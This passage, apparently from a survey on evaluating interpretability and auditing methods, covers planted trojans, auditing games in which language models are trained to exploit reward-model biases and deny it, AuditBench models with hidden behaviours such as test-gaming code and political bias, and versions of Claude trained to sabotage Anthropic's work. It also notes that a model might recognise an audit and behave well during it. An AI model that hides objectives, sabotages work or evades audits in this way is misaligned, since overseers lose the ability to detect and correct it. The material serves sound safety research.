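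The first network labeled images of handwritten digits as 0 or 1 and was right on 95.58 percent of the test images. Casper's hints included a picture of the digit 1. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, in *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges*, found that the network compared each image with this picture. It labeled images 1 if they were very similar to the picture or to its negative, and 0 otherwise. Their version of the rule matched the network's labels on 96.2 percent of the images, and Casper confirmed it.

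They also located the mechanism in a layer of 200 neurons, where 48 detected the picture, 31 detected its negative, and 121 did nothing useful. Their first test of this claim failed because they set the neurons that detected the negative to zero. These neurons normally contribute less than zero when they detect nothing, so the network labeled almost every image 1. They then replaced each neuron's activation with its lowest value on any image. Ablating one group this way reduced accuracy to chance on the images that group was supposed to detect and hardly affected accuracy on the images the other group detected.

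In a stricter test, the researchers replaced the network's activations with activations from other images that should be equivalent if their account was right. About 93 to 94 percent of the network's labels stayed the same, which is strong evidence for both the rule and its location. But one person had already found the rule by trying inputs, without looking inside the network. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper attributes this to a hint he gave and says he regrets giving it.

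The second network took two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and output 0 or 1. In the second part of *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges*, the same two researchers showed that the network roughly applied two learned filters to each pair of numbers and output 1 if the pair passed both. When they replaced activations in ways that, by their account, should not affect the output, the network was about 94 percent accurate, compared with 98.6 percent when intact.

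The solvers did not recover Casper's rule, which involved squares, square roots and remainders. They argued that nobody could recover it from the network, because the network had mostly memorized its training examples and filled in the gaps between them. Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk".

Every planted-bug test has a weakness. Experimenters know what they put into the training data, but the network may have learned something else from it. Suppose that every wrongly labeled complaint in the example network's training data contained "Tuesday night", and the network learned to respond to "night". A participant who names "night" would be right about the network but marked wrong, because the answer key lists "Tuesday".

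Experimenters can check for this before the test. In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues added each misleading signal to images that the network had labeled differently, and counted how often the network switched to the signal's label. They called a network faulty if it switched in more than 85 percent of cases, and fault-free if it switched in fewer than 10 percent for every signal. Adding "Tuesday" to the 490 complaints without it would make the original example network switch in every case.

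The challenges cannot show how well people in general find hidden rules. The two solvers were experienced and worked for about 24 hours on each problem, and others who tried got stuck.

### Networks with a known circuit

To score whether a participant has located the right components, experimenters need to know how the network works inside. One solution is to build the network from a program. *Tracr* (2023) presents a tool that translates readable code into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Experimenters can then check the participant's answers against the code.

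*InterpBench* (2024) offers 86 small transformers trained to follow known circuits, which makes their weights more like those of ordinary networks. The paper uses them to compare automatic methods for finding circuits, and some methods did much better than others. Experimenters could also use such networks to test people, by showing them a circuit diagram and asking which component does what. However, each network performs only one simple task, whereas a language model performs many at once.

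Even with an answer key, there may be no single answer to where the fault is. In the version of the example network with fifty units that detect "Tuesday", a participant might name ten of them. All ten are correct, so precision is 100 percent and recall is 20 percent. But ablating these ten changes no outputs, because the remaining forty are enough to produce the same verdict. The participant has therefore found part of the fault according to the answer key, but nothing according to the intervention test.

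Repairs do not settle the question either. In the network with one trigger unit, an engineer can correct the ten complaints in at least four ways:

- Cut the connection that carries the word "Tuesday" to the unit.
- Ablate the unit.
- Set the weight between the unit and the sentiment score to zero.
- Add a new unit that subtracts the same amount whenever a review mentions Tuesday.

All four repairs leave the other 990 outputs unchanged. The last repair works even though the engineer never touches the faulty unit, so a successful repair in one place does not show that the fault was there.

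Researchers often claim that a particular component of a language model stores a fact, and support the claim by showing that editing the component changes the model's answer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues that this does not show that the component was the only place, or the best place, to make the edit. It found that evidence about where a fact is stored did not predict where an edit would work. Experimenters should therefore score locating and repairing separately, and compare a repair at the place a participant named with repairs elsewhere.

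### Letting a person choose what to remove

In some repairs, a person decides what to change by judging the network's internal features. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduces SHIFT, a method that finds the features that influence a classifier's output. A person then inspects these features and ablates the ones they judge irrelevant to the task. Sawant and Krejčí give the example of a classifier that relies on gender to decide whether a text is about a doctor or a nurse. A person using SHIFT could remove the features that detect feminine pronouns. Marks and colleagues report that the method helped a classifier generalize better.

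This is a demanding test of the tool, because a misleading label would lead the person to remove the wrong feature. It demands less of the person. Someone who sees the features "praise", "cold food" and "Tuesday" in the example network can remove "Tuesday" because weekdays have nothing to do with sentiment, without knowing that the network makes errors or whether the feature raises or lowers the score. They may also remove too much. If they discard a feature labeled "waiting time" because it sounds neutral, the network may start to misjudge complaints about slow service.

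*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) uses a similar task. In six sessions, computer science graduate students marked the concepts they considered spurious in two kinds of image network. Comparing such marks with the known fault measures the person's judgment, whereas the accuracy of the repaired network also depends on how well the repair method works.

### Planted faults and natural ones

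Casper and colleagues point out that finding a planted trojan may be much easier than real debugging, because planting one tends to create a strong link between the trigger and the output. A trojan also has a definite trigger that somebody chose, whereas a natural fault may depend on several conditions at once. The researchers partly allowed for this by making half of their patch and style triggers work only on one kind of photograph. For example, a green star worked only on pictures of wallets.

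Planted faults may be harder to find in another respect. A network trained on ordinary photographs may learn to associate forks with food, which people could guess without any tool, but nobody would guess that a fork means "cicada". Trojans are therefore better for testing whether the tool supplied the answer, but they prevent people from using background knowledge as they would in practice. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from current debugging tests may not carry over to real use, and proposes a shared collection of faulty models.

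Participants in a test also tend to know more than a real user. If they are asked which of eight objects is the trigger, they learn that there is a fault, that an object sets it off, and that the object is on the list. Someone inspecting a real network knows none of this. They also don't know when to stop looking, because finding nothing could mean either that the network is sound or that the tool is poor.

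### What a score means when half the networks have no fault

If every network in a test is faulty, a participant who always says "faulty" gets a perfect score for noticing. Including fault-free networks prevents this. Let h be the share of faulty networks that a participant calls faulty, and f the share of fault-free networks that they wrongly call faulty. When half the networks have no fault,

accuracy = (h + 1 − f) / 2

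and the probability that a network they call faulty really is faulty is h / (h + f).

| Participant | h | f | Accuracy | Probability that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "faulty" | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Suspicious | 90% | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| Cautious | 60% | 10% | 75% | 86% |

The suspicious participant finds more faults but is less accurate overall. Which participant is more useful depends on how much harm a missed fault would do and how long a false alarm takes to investigate, so experimenters should report h and f separately.

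These probabilities apply only when half the networks are faulty. If one network in a hundred is faulty, the cautious participant correctly calls 0.6 percent of all networks faulty and wrongly calls another 9.9 percent faulty. Only about 6 percent of the participant's "faulty" verdicts (0.6 / 10.5) are then correct.

Fault-free networks also change what a score for naming the trigger means. Suppose participants must choose one of eight triggers or "no fault", and half the networks have no fault. Participants who always choose a trigger and get it right in 49 percent of the faulty networks score 24.5 percent overall, while someone who answers "no fault" every time without looking scores 50 percent. The overall score is misleading unless the experimenter also reports separate scores for faulty and fault-free networks.

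Heatmaps can produce false alarms. In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to estimate a patient's age from hand X-rays. In the faulty version, a hospital tag revealed which patients had not reached puberty. They then showed X-rays with the tag to a network that did not rely on it, and compared its heatmaps with an ideal one that marked only the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical and two random images score close to 0, the average similarity was between 0.46 and 0.61, depending on the method. A viewer could easily conclude from such a heatmap that the fault-free network used the tag.

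*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations of faulty and fault-free networks, and argues that some methods may reveal faults the user does not know about. People may not notice the differences, however; the participants who saw highlighted backgrounds still recommended the network.

### Tools tuned to the known kind of fault

Developers who know what kind of bug to expect can build a tool that finds little besides that kind. In the competition, the two entries that named all four secret triggers used methods that compare the faulty network with a fault-free one. Nicolson's method, for instance, ranks concepts by how much more strongly they influence the faulty network. This is a clever way to find a trojan added to an otherwise normal network, but it is less useful for a fault that arose in ordinary training, because the developer may have no fault-free version,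 or the comparison network may have the same fault.

The methods of Yun and colleagues and of Moore and colleagues also discourage pictures that resemble the output class. This makes sense when the trigger looks nothing like that class, as when a fork triggers the output "cicada". But if a network misclassified every large brown insect as a cicada, these methods might suppress the pictures that would reveal the error.

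Developers can tune a tool to a test without intending to deceive. In 2023, Casper and colleagues based two new methods on the one that had done best on their 12 trojans, then tested the new methods on the same trojans. One of them, SNAFUE, was among the best in that test, but in the competition it led Nguyen to only one of the four secret triggers. Evidence from one user and four triggers is not enough to prove that the earlier result was inflated, but it shows why a test needs faults that the tool's developers have not seen.

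Entrants in the competition knew that there were four trojans, that each trigger was a natural object, and which outputs to examine. Organizers could make the test stricter by handing out several networks, some without faults, and not revealing the type of fault or the affected outputs. A tool that only looked for out-of-place objects would then produce false alarms on the fault-free networks and miss other types of fault.

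## Detecting a hidden behavior

Someone looking for a planted bug usually knows roughly what to look for. The entrants in Casper and colleagues' competition, for example, knew that every trigger was an object and knew which output each one caused. People looking for a hidden behavior get a working language model and, at most, a warning that something may be wrong with it. They don't know whether it flatters its users, favors a country or writes faulty code. In ordinary use the model shows at most a few oddities, and the experimenters have usually trained it not to disclose the behavior when asked.

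Hints make a hidden behavior much easier to detect. In *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, one team trained pairs of similar models in which only one had a hidden harmful behavior, and another team had to identify that model. With hints, one approach identified the right image network every time. For language models, effective methods needed some hints about the kind of input that triggers the behavior.

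### How an auditing game works

Researchers test detection with an auditing game:

1. One group, the red team, trains a hidden behavior into a model and trains the model to deny it.
2. The red team checks that the model shows the behavior, including in situations the training did not cover, and that it rarely admits it.
3. Other groups, the blue teams, receive the model but do not learn what the behavior is. The rules determine which tools and data they can use.
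4. The blue teams investigate until their time runs out, then describe what they found in their own words.
5. The red team grades the reports against the behavior it trained into the model.

The second step matters because, as with planted bugs, the model may have learned something other than what the red team intended.

### Training a model to please its graders

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an auditing game at Anthropic. Developers train chatbots partly on scores from a reward model, a second model trained to imitate human ratings. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot with information about these mistakes could exploit them to get higher scores, even when users would dislike the result.

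The red team invented 52 such mistakes, or biases. For instance, reward models supposedly prefer recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish, and mark down advice to see a doctor. The team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up articles, memos and papers that reported these biases as fact, then trained the model to exploit 47 of them. One of the 47 was a bias against admitting that flaws in training affect a chatbot's behavior, so the model was also trained to hide its objective.

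A model that had only picked up 47 habits would have no reason to exploit the other five biases. The red team therefore measured an exploitation rate for each bias:

exploitation rate = replies that show the bias / replies in which it could appear

If 50 replies contain a recipe and 20 of these recipes include chocolate, the rate is 40 percent. During training, the rate also rose for the five biases that the model had only read about. In another test, the model read several news articles, one of which reported a new bias, and answered a question about a different article. It adopted the new bias more often when the article attributed it to reward models than to others, such as mathematicians, so the model had not just become more suggestible.

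These checks are good evidence that the red team knew the right answer. Marks and colleagues define a model as having an objective if its behavior is consistent with pursuing that objective across many situations. The checks do not show how the network represents the objective or which components produce the behavior.

### Four blind teams

The teams first investigated freely. They were then due to be given one odd behavior, ending poems with lines about the poem itself. Their task was to explain its cause and list other behaviors with the same cause. A report was correct if it attributed the behavior to known reward-model biases and identified at least 47 of the 52 biases (more than 90 percent).

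Three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data. About one in 10,000 documents in the largest sample was made up. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model.

| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Hours worked | Person-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | A feature for reward-model biases | 1.5 | 1.5 | correct |
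| 2 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | Odd replies, then a feature for reward-model biases | 11 | 31 | correct |
| 3 | Weights and data, no sparse autoencoders | Questioning, then searching the data for words | 6 | 10 | correct |
| 4 | Messages only | – | 14+ | 70+ | failed |

"Hours worked" counts the time when at least one team member was working. For the successful teams, both times end when the team discovered that the model had learned about the biases, because the rest was easy.

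One researcher made Team 1's discovery by giving the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looking at which features were active at the period that ended it. After checking almost 200 features, the researcher found one whose activating examples were the made-up documents.

Team 2 collected odd replies, such as an answer that ended with an unrelated film recommendation, and found a feature that was active where the subject changed abruptly. A similar feature led them to private notes that the red team had accidentally left in 44 of about 70,000 training conversations. By imitating the notes, they got the model to reveal more odd behaviors. When they finally gave the model a list of everything they had found, the eighth most active feature was one for reward-model biases.

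Team 3 wrote the opening of the model's reply to look like private notes about what not to mention, then had the model continue it. Some of the hundreds of continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, the fictional source of the biases. The team was about to search the data for these terms when a search for a fictional person's name happened to turn up one of the made-up documents.

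Team 4 noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average. But they identified fewer than 15 percent of the behaviors and could not rule out that somebody had trained each odd behavior into the model separately.

### Internals, training data or questioning

All three successful teams found the made-up documents, and could then list the biases by reading the data or asking the model. Two teams found the documents using features and the third by questioning the model, so the task didn't strictly require access to the model's internals.

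Marks and colleagues later checked whether Team 1 had needed the features. They used a small separate language model to rank the training documents by similarity in meaning to Team 1's sentence, and one of the made-up documents came 20th. This search is much like a no-explanation baseline because it does not use the audited model. Team 1's success is therefore weak evidence that features reveal a model's hidden behavior.

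Features were more useful when the search started from an example of the behavior. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes an omelette recipe to which the model has added chocolate. Searching the data for similar texts finds only more recipes, but the features active while the model writes the recipe include some for reward-model biases. In ordinary conversations, 83 features were active more than 90 percent of the time at the marker that opens the model's turn, and two of these were for reward-model biases. But the researchers who made these checks already knew the answer. An auditor who didn't would have had to recognize the two features among the 83.

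The results also do not prove that training data was essential. Team 4 differed from the other teams not only in access but also in that its members came from outside Anthropic. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, Team 4 would still have a one in four chance of being that team. A team could also solve the task through conversation alone, because the model described all 52 biases when asked about the Oxford study, and Team 3 had learned of this study by questioning the model.

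The comparison between Teams 1 and 2 is even less informative, because the organizers split them based on a result. Marks and colleagues had planned a single team with sparse autoencoders, but one member in New York found the documents within 90 minutes, before most of the others in California were awake. The organizers then made this person Team 1, which has the best time in the table, and the rest Team 2.

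### The open replication

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained the same objective into Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, and published the trained model and its training data. This model also learned to exploit biases that its later training had left out.

Questioning was less successful. In the original study, the model revealed information about the biases in 1.2 percent of samples when it wrote the user's messages, and in 11.4 percent when it continued a text about "the assistant". In the replication, both rates were close to zero after the model was trained not to admit to the biases. Marks and colleagues had cut this part of their training short for technical reasons, so questioning may have worked unusually well on their model.

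The model's internals still showed a trace of the objective. Sheshadri and colleagues examined the 20 features that were most active at the start of the model's turns. One was active on the made-up documents and also when the model mentioned a country's population for no reason, used unnecessary decimals or recommended a film. This suggests the model had connected these behaviors with what it had read about reward models.

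An auditor could still have overlooked the feature. In the original Llama model, it responds mainly to technical and scientific text, such as chemistry terms, so an auditor working from those examples might label it "technical content". The researchers did not run a game with human teams and are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team.

### An investigating agent with interchangeable tools

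A person can play a given auditing game only once, because afterward they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language-model agent as the investigator, which made it possible to repeat the game thousands of times.

Sheshadri and colleagues released 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors. One behavior is giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, another is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and another is cheating on programming problems by writing code that only passes the tests. Each behavior was trained into four models, which learned it either from example conversations or from documents that described it, and then received either weaker or stronger training against confessing. Without training against confessing, models that had learned from documents confessed on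 about 51 percent of test prompts, compared with about 9 percent for those that had learned from conversations.

The agent exchanged messages with a model, kept notes and finished with up to ten guesses about the hidden behavior. Another language model, which was given the right answer, judged whether any guess matched it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always send ordinary messages, and usually had one additional tool.

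Some of the tools are black-box, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. With the first three tools in the table, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once, and the agent sees all the results.

| Additional tool | Audits that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
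| Many replies whose opening words are given | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing each prompt | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditor with standard test scenarios | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

White-box tools, which read or change activations, helped mainly with easier models. For models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the agent's success rate averaged 46.9 percent with the five white-box tools, compared with 40.2 percent with ordinary messages alone. For models with the stronger training, these tools reduced the agent's success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. This is surprising because that training targeted questioning, not tools that read activations.

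A black-box tool helped the agent audit the model that praises Anthropic researchers. The agent rarely found the behavior with ordinary messages. The tool made the model write the user's messages, and the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated such users. It found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 audits in the versions with weaker training against confessing.

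### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without the agent. In one version, they gave a language model a tool's output and asked it to guess the behavior. In another, they told a language model the behavior and asked it to judge whether individual outputs were strong evidence for it. Tools that did well on their own did not always help the agent, a mismatch they call the tool-to-agent gap.

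In two thirds of the audits where the agent had a tool for making the model continue a text, it never used the tool. A tool could also mislead the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating these. In other cases, the agent saw the right evidence but did not think of the right explanation. For the model that cheats on programming problems, a sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

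A tool can produce useful evidence much more often than it leads an agent to the right answer. Suppose an agent uses a tool in only a third of audits, the tool produces useful evidence in 90 percent of those, and the agent draws the right conclusion from that evidence 80 percent of the time. The tool then leads to the answer in ⅓ × 0.9 × 0.8, or 24 percent, of audits.

A judge who already knows the hidden behavior tends to overestimate how much a tool would help someone find it. Suppose a tool lists the example network's features as "praise", "cold food", "waiting time" and "Tuesday". Anyone who knows that Tuesday is the trigger will consider this strong evidence, but an investigator who doesn't may assume that the network recognizes weekdays for some harmless reason. Human investigators can miss the clue in the same way, so showing that a feature list contains the answer doesn't show that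 the list helps anyone find it.

### A person working with an automated auditor

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a version of the audit Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and compared them with two benign versions. The researchers call the saboteurs "overt" because the training did not teach them to hide the sabotage from auditors. The sabotage appeared mostly in work for Anthropic and in some other programming tasks, so an auditor still had to find a situation in which it occurred.

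Petri, the automated auditor, generated about 2,100 test conversations from 700 scenarios. Sam Bowman, a researcher who also does this job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge all five models. He was more than 97 percent certain that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company, and put the probability below 50 percent for each benign model. All five judgments were right. Someone guessing at random would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, or 1 in 10 if they knew there were three saboteurs.

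Petri's summary reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but combining thousands of conversations hid the evidence. For example, if 20 of 2,000 conversations score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2, the average is 2.08, hardly different from the average for a model that always scores 2. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself.

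The benign models looked suspicious too. One gave a clearly false report while monitoring another system, though Bowman could not find further clear examples of sabotage. Both behaved worse than the public Claude models. If they had behaved as well, the average scores alone would have revealed all three saboteurs, so Petri's poor result depends partly on which benign models the researchers chose.

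### Whether finding a behavior shows understanding

People can find a hidden behavior without knowing how the network produces it. Bowman identified the sabotaging models from conversations and the models' written reasoning, but this evidence did not show which components caused the sabotage. Team 3 likewise worked only with the model's replies and training data.

Even the features for reward-model biases did not make the mechanism clear. Anthropic describes these features as causally responsible for the chocolate in the recipe. But Marks and colleagues report that for some biases, steering the model with the feature made the biased reply less likely rather than more, and they did not yet understand why.

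People can also understand much of a network and still miss the behavior. Someone might know how the example network computes its sentiment score and what every unit except the trigger unit does. They would fail to detect the fault, even though they understand the network far better than a restaurant owner who finds the fault by chance.

Marks and colleagues asked teams to name a cause that connects the model's odd behaviors, such as putting chocolate in recipes and ending poems with lines about the poem itself. Somebody who knows this cause, unlike somebody who has only memorized the 52 biases, can answer Woodward's what-if questions, such as what the model would do if it read that reward models had started to prefer limericks. A correct report is therefore evidence of a good functional model, though not of a structural one.

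This evidence would be stronger if the teams had worked out the cause from the model's behavior. They read much of the explanation in documents that described the biases and explained why chatbots exploit them, though they still had to conclude that the documents applied to this model. Asking them afterwards to predict the model's replies in new situations could have shown how well they understood the explanation.

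### Crediting the person, the tool or the agent

When an agent does the searching, the score belongs to the person and the agent together. The saboteur audit shows how much of the usual comparison can be missing:

| | Without Petri | With Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Without a person | – | 1 of 3 saboteurs |
| With a person | not tested | 3 of 3 saboteurs |

The second column shows that Bowman's reading identified two more saboteurs than Petri's summaries had revealed. Nobody tested a person without Petri, so the bottom row can't show how much Petri helped Bowman. It probably helped a lot, since one person could hardly hold 2,100 conversations in two hours.

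The person can also do much less than they did here. If an agent reports that the example network calls complaints positive when they mention Tuesday, and a person copies this into the final report, the report is correct even if the person has not understood it. To find out whether the person understands, the experimenter would have to question them without the tool, as with the operator who tried switches one by one.

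No people took part in the AuditBench experiments, so the results show how much each tool helped one agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Patient researchers might benefit less than the agent from having many prompts written for them, because they would try many prompts anyway. They might benefit more from a list of features if they were better than the agent at guessing what the features had in common. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the way a tool presents its output may matter less as agents become more capable.

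### Grading answers in free form

Multiple-choice questions have a right answer, but a report in the investigator's own words may be partly right. These are five possible reports on the example network:

| Report | Right effect? | Right trigger? | Right mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The network is unreliable." | no | no | no |
| "It is too kind to some complaints." | yes | no | no |
| "It calls complaints positive if they mention a weekday." | yes | too broad | no |
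| "It calls complaints positive if they mention Tuesday." | yes | yes | no |
| "A unit that detects 'Tuesday' outweighs the sentiment score." | yes | yes | yes |

A lenient grader might accept the last four reports and a strict one only the last two. To compare success rates, researchers therefore need to know how strict each grader was. AuditBench instructs its grader to reject vague observations and accept only guesses that strongly imply the real behavior.

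A less subjective method is to have someone who has read only the report predict the network's outputs. Given ten complaints that mention Tuesday and ten that mention Thursday, a reader of the report about weekdays predicts 50 percent of the outputs correctly, and a reader of the report about Tuesday predicts 100 percent correctly. This method cannot distinguish the last two reports because both lead to the same predictions.

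Investigators may also find a real behavior other than the one they are scored on finding. When Sheshadri and colleagues checked their first set of models, they found that some wrote the user's next message after finishing a reply. A mistake in the training data caused this, and it happened in 20.3 percent of the audits they sampled. An investigator who reported it as the hidden behavior would have been scored as wrong, even though the model did behave that way. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments, but the models may still have odd behaviors inherited from Llama.

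### Few models and artificial behaviors

Marks and colleagues tested four teams on one model, and Treutlein and colleagues tested one auditor on five models. AuditBench is much larger, with 896 audits for each set of tools, but these audits cover only 14 behaviors and the main results come from a single base model. Repeating an audit 16 times gives a more precise success rate for the audited model, but it doesn't show whether the tool would work on other models.

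The behaviors are also artificial. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their game may have been unrealistically easy for teams with access to the training data, because a few documents explained exactly what was wrong. When a behavior arises in ordinary training, the data may contain no such documents.

The success rate of an audit depends heavily on how the model was taught the behavior and trained not to confess it. Averaged over all tools, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of audits when models had learned the behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2 percent when they had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, and in those audits no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary messages. Nobody knows which kind of model is more like one that develops a harmful behavior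 by itself. A capable model might also recognize an audit and behave well during it, so finding nothing would be weak evidence that the model is safe.

False alarms are hard to judge from these studies. Every scored model in AuditBench had a hidden behavior, and the agent knew this from its instructions, so the success rates don't measure how often it would accuse a harmless model. The saboteur audit did include benign models, as a good planted-bug test does, but only two. An auditor who wrongly accused half of all benign models would still have a 25 percent chance of clearing both.

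### Long lists of guesses and tools that fit the training method

An investigator who can submit many guesses may succeed without finding anything. The AuditBench agent can submit up to ten, and one right guess counts as success. Its instructions encourage it to submit close to ten if the evidence supports that many. The 14 behaviors are public, and each occurs in four of the 56 models. An agent that knew the list could submit the same ten behaviors every time, without looking at any model, and succeed on 40 of the 56, or 71 percent. With the best tool, the AuditBench agent succeeded on 58.0 percent.

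Experimenters can prevent this by using unpublished behaviors and counting wrong guesses. If one of ten guesses is right, precision is only 10 percent. They can also score only the guess that the investigator considers most likely. Marks and colleagues required teams to find more than 90 percent of the biases. This rule has a similar weakness because it measures recall and does not by itself penalize wrong guesses. But the teams also had to name the cause, which they could not have done just by listing many behaviors.

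Tool builders can get better results by choosing models whose training suits the tool. For example, a tool that has the model continue a text works especially well on models that learned their behavior from documents. When these models also had the weaker training against confessing, the tool reached 86.6 percent, compared with 58.0 percent overall.

Sparse autoencoders can fit a test in a similar way. The ones in Marks and colleagues' game were trained partly on the made-up documents, which made it possible for them to form a feature for reward-model biases. The autoencoder in the replication was not trained on these documents, and its feature was harder to interpret.

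As with trojans, builders may test a tool on the models they used to develop it. Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted their tools using 12 of the 56 models. Their main example of a sparse autoencoder helping the agent comes from one of these 12, whose hidden behavior is skepticism of AI regulation. The agent found this behavior in 8 of 16 audits with the autoencoder and in 1 of 16 without it.

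## Replacing the human participant with a language model

Many recent prediction tests use language models, called simulator models or simulators, instead of human participants. In Mayne and colleagues' study of self-explanations, for example, five simulators made all the predictions.

Simulators make it practical to run experiments that would take far too long with people. Hase and Bansal's students made 2,166 predictions in their whole study, while each simulator in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* made about 10,000 with each type of prompt. A simulator also keeps no memory between prompts, so it can take the same test with and without an explanation and, unlike a person, not benefit from practice.

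### When a simulator's score applies to people

A simulator may start with more information about the subject than a person has, or its training data may have included the test items and their right answers. It then scores higher without an explanation and has less room to improve with one, so the explanation looks less useful than it would be to a person.

Simulators and people may also use an explanation differently. A simulator can take in a list of 5,000 feature labels at once, while a person will skim it and remember a few. A person sees at a glance where a heatmap is brightest, but a text-only simulator needs that information listed as words and numbers.

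Language models and people may make different errors even if their average scores are the same. Suppose one explanation of the example network describes the trigger word "Tuesday" and another describes how the network scores sentiment. Language models score 70 percent with the first explanation and 90 percent with the second, while people score 90 percent with the first and 70 percent with the second. Both groups average 80 percent, but an experimenter who relied on the language models would choose the explanation that helps people less.

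How closely the two have to match depends on the claim:

| Claim about people | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| The explanation raises their accuracy by 10 points | Simulators and people gain about the same amount |
| Explanation A helps them more than explanation B | Simulators and people benefit in the same order |
| The explanation does not help them | Explanations that fail to help simulators also fail to help people |

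### Scores above 0.7 without an explanation

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* examines how much simulators depend on explanations. Each simulator had to predict how a network had classified 20 short texts, for example film reviews by sentiment or biographies by profession. The network had classified about half of these texts wrongly. Every prompt described the task and, in the main experiment, named the classes. Some prompts also contained 20 other texts with the network's outputs, explanations, or both.

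The explanations were word weights from LIME, justifications written by a language model, or concepts that a sparse autoencoder or similar method extracted from the network's activations. The four simulators were openly available models with 8 billion to about 14 billion parameters.

With only the task description and the class names, simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets. This is surprising because half the outputs were errors:

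score = (share of correct outputs matched + share of errors matched) / 2

A simulator that always gave the right answer would match every correct output and no errors, and score 0.5. To reach 0.7, a simulator has to match at least 40 percent of the errors, since (1 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.7. If it matches only 90 percent of the correct outputs, it has to match 50 percent of the errors.

The simulators had no information about the particular network, so they must have tended to make the same mistakes as the network, just as people and a network may misjudge the same sarcastic reviews. An experimenter who saw only the score could mistake these shared errors for knowledge of the network.

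Explanations did little to raise the simulators' scores. For three of the four simulators, concepts generally raised the score by one to three points, and the other explanations helped less or not at all. For the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, most explanations lowered it. Between 77 and 90 percent of predictions were the same across different prompts, including the prompt with only class names.

Results on IMDB film reviews show most clearly that the simulators were judging the reviews themselves instead of predicting the network's outputs. Given only the class names, each simulator classified more than 90 percent of the reviews correctly, but whatever the prompt, their predictions matched the network's outputs only 45 to 53 percent of the time. Telling simulators to reproduce another classifier's output, even when they disagreed with it, did not solve the problem and lowered their scores in most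 conditions.

The content of the explanation sometimes made no difference to the score. One method described the network's "dentist" class with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another listed "Ph.D." and "Professor" as concepts that counted against the class. On the biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, each method had an average score of 0.712.

The researchers suspect that simulators mostly solve the classification task directly and that explanations change only a few of their answers. They caution that the results do not prove that simulators do not use the explanations, since a prediction can also stay the same because the explanation supports it or contains nothing new. Explanations helped most clearly on texts with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators' own predictions were less useful. Larger simulators, or ones that reason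 before answering, might behave differently.

### An explanation that only names the class

Experiments can stop simulators from solving the task directly by hiding the class names. The simulator has to answer "Class 0" or "Class 1" and infer what each class means from the examples and explanations. But an explanation can then raise the score just by revealing the hidden names.

To show this, the researchers made up an "explanation" whose only concept was the class name, such as "surgeon" for Class 0. It contained no information about how the network makes decisions. With the class names hidden, it scored 2.2 points higher than the best real method and 13.8 points higher than prompts without explanations. With the class names visible, it scored only 0.2 points higher than prompts without explanations, and the difference was not statistically significant.

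The example network shows how misleading such a ranking can be. Suppose a simulator sees no examples and has to predict Class 0 or Class 1 for all 1,000 reviews:

| Explanation | Outputs it can predict | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | none, so it guesses | 50% |
| "Reviews that mention Tuesday are always Class 1" | the 20 with "Tuesday"; it guesses the rest | 51% |
| "Class 1 means positive" | all except the 10 errors | 99% |

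The true explanation of the fault scores 48 points lower than a translation of the label. Replacing class names in the explanations with other words would not fully solve the problem, because "surgeon" is almost as easy to guess from "operating theater".

The researchers recommend that experimenters:

- include extra network errors, because these reveal most about the particular network;
- compare every method with a baseline that only leaks the labels;
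- use several simulators, report their results separately and favor the more capable ones;
- repeat the test often enough for stable results, and report how large the effects are as well as whether they are significant;
- choose tasks that are new or difficult enough that simulators cannot easily solve them from what they already know.

Favoring capable simulators makes sense when testing whether an explanation contains usable information. But the results may be less relevant to people, who may lack some of the knowledge stored in the simulator or be unable to follow an explanation that it can use.

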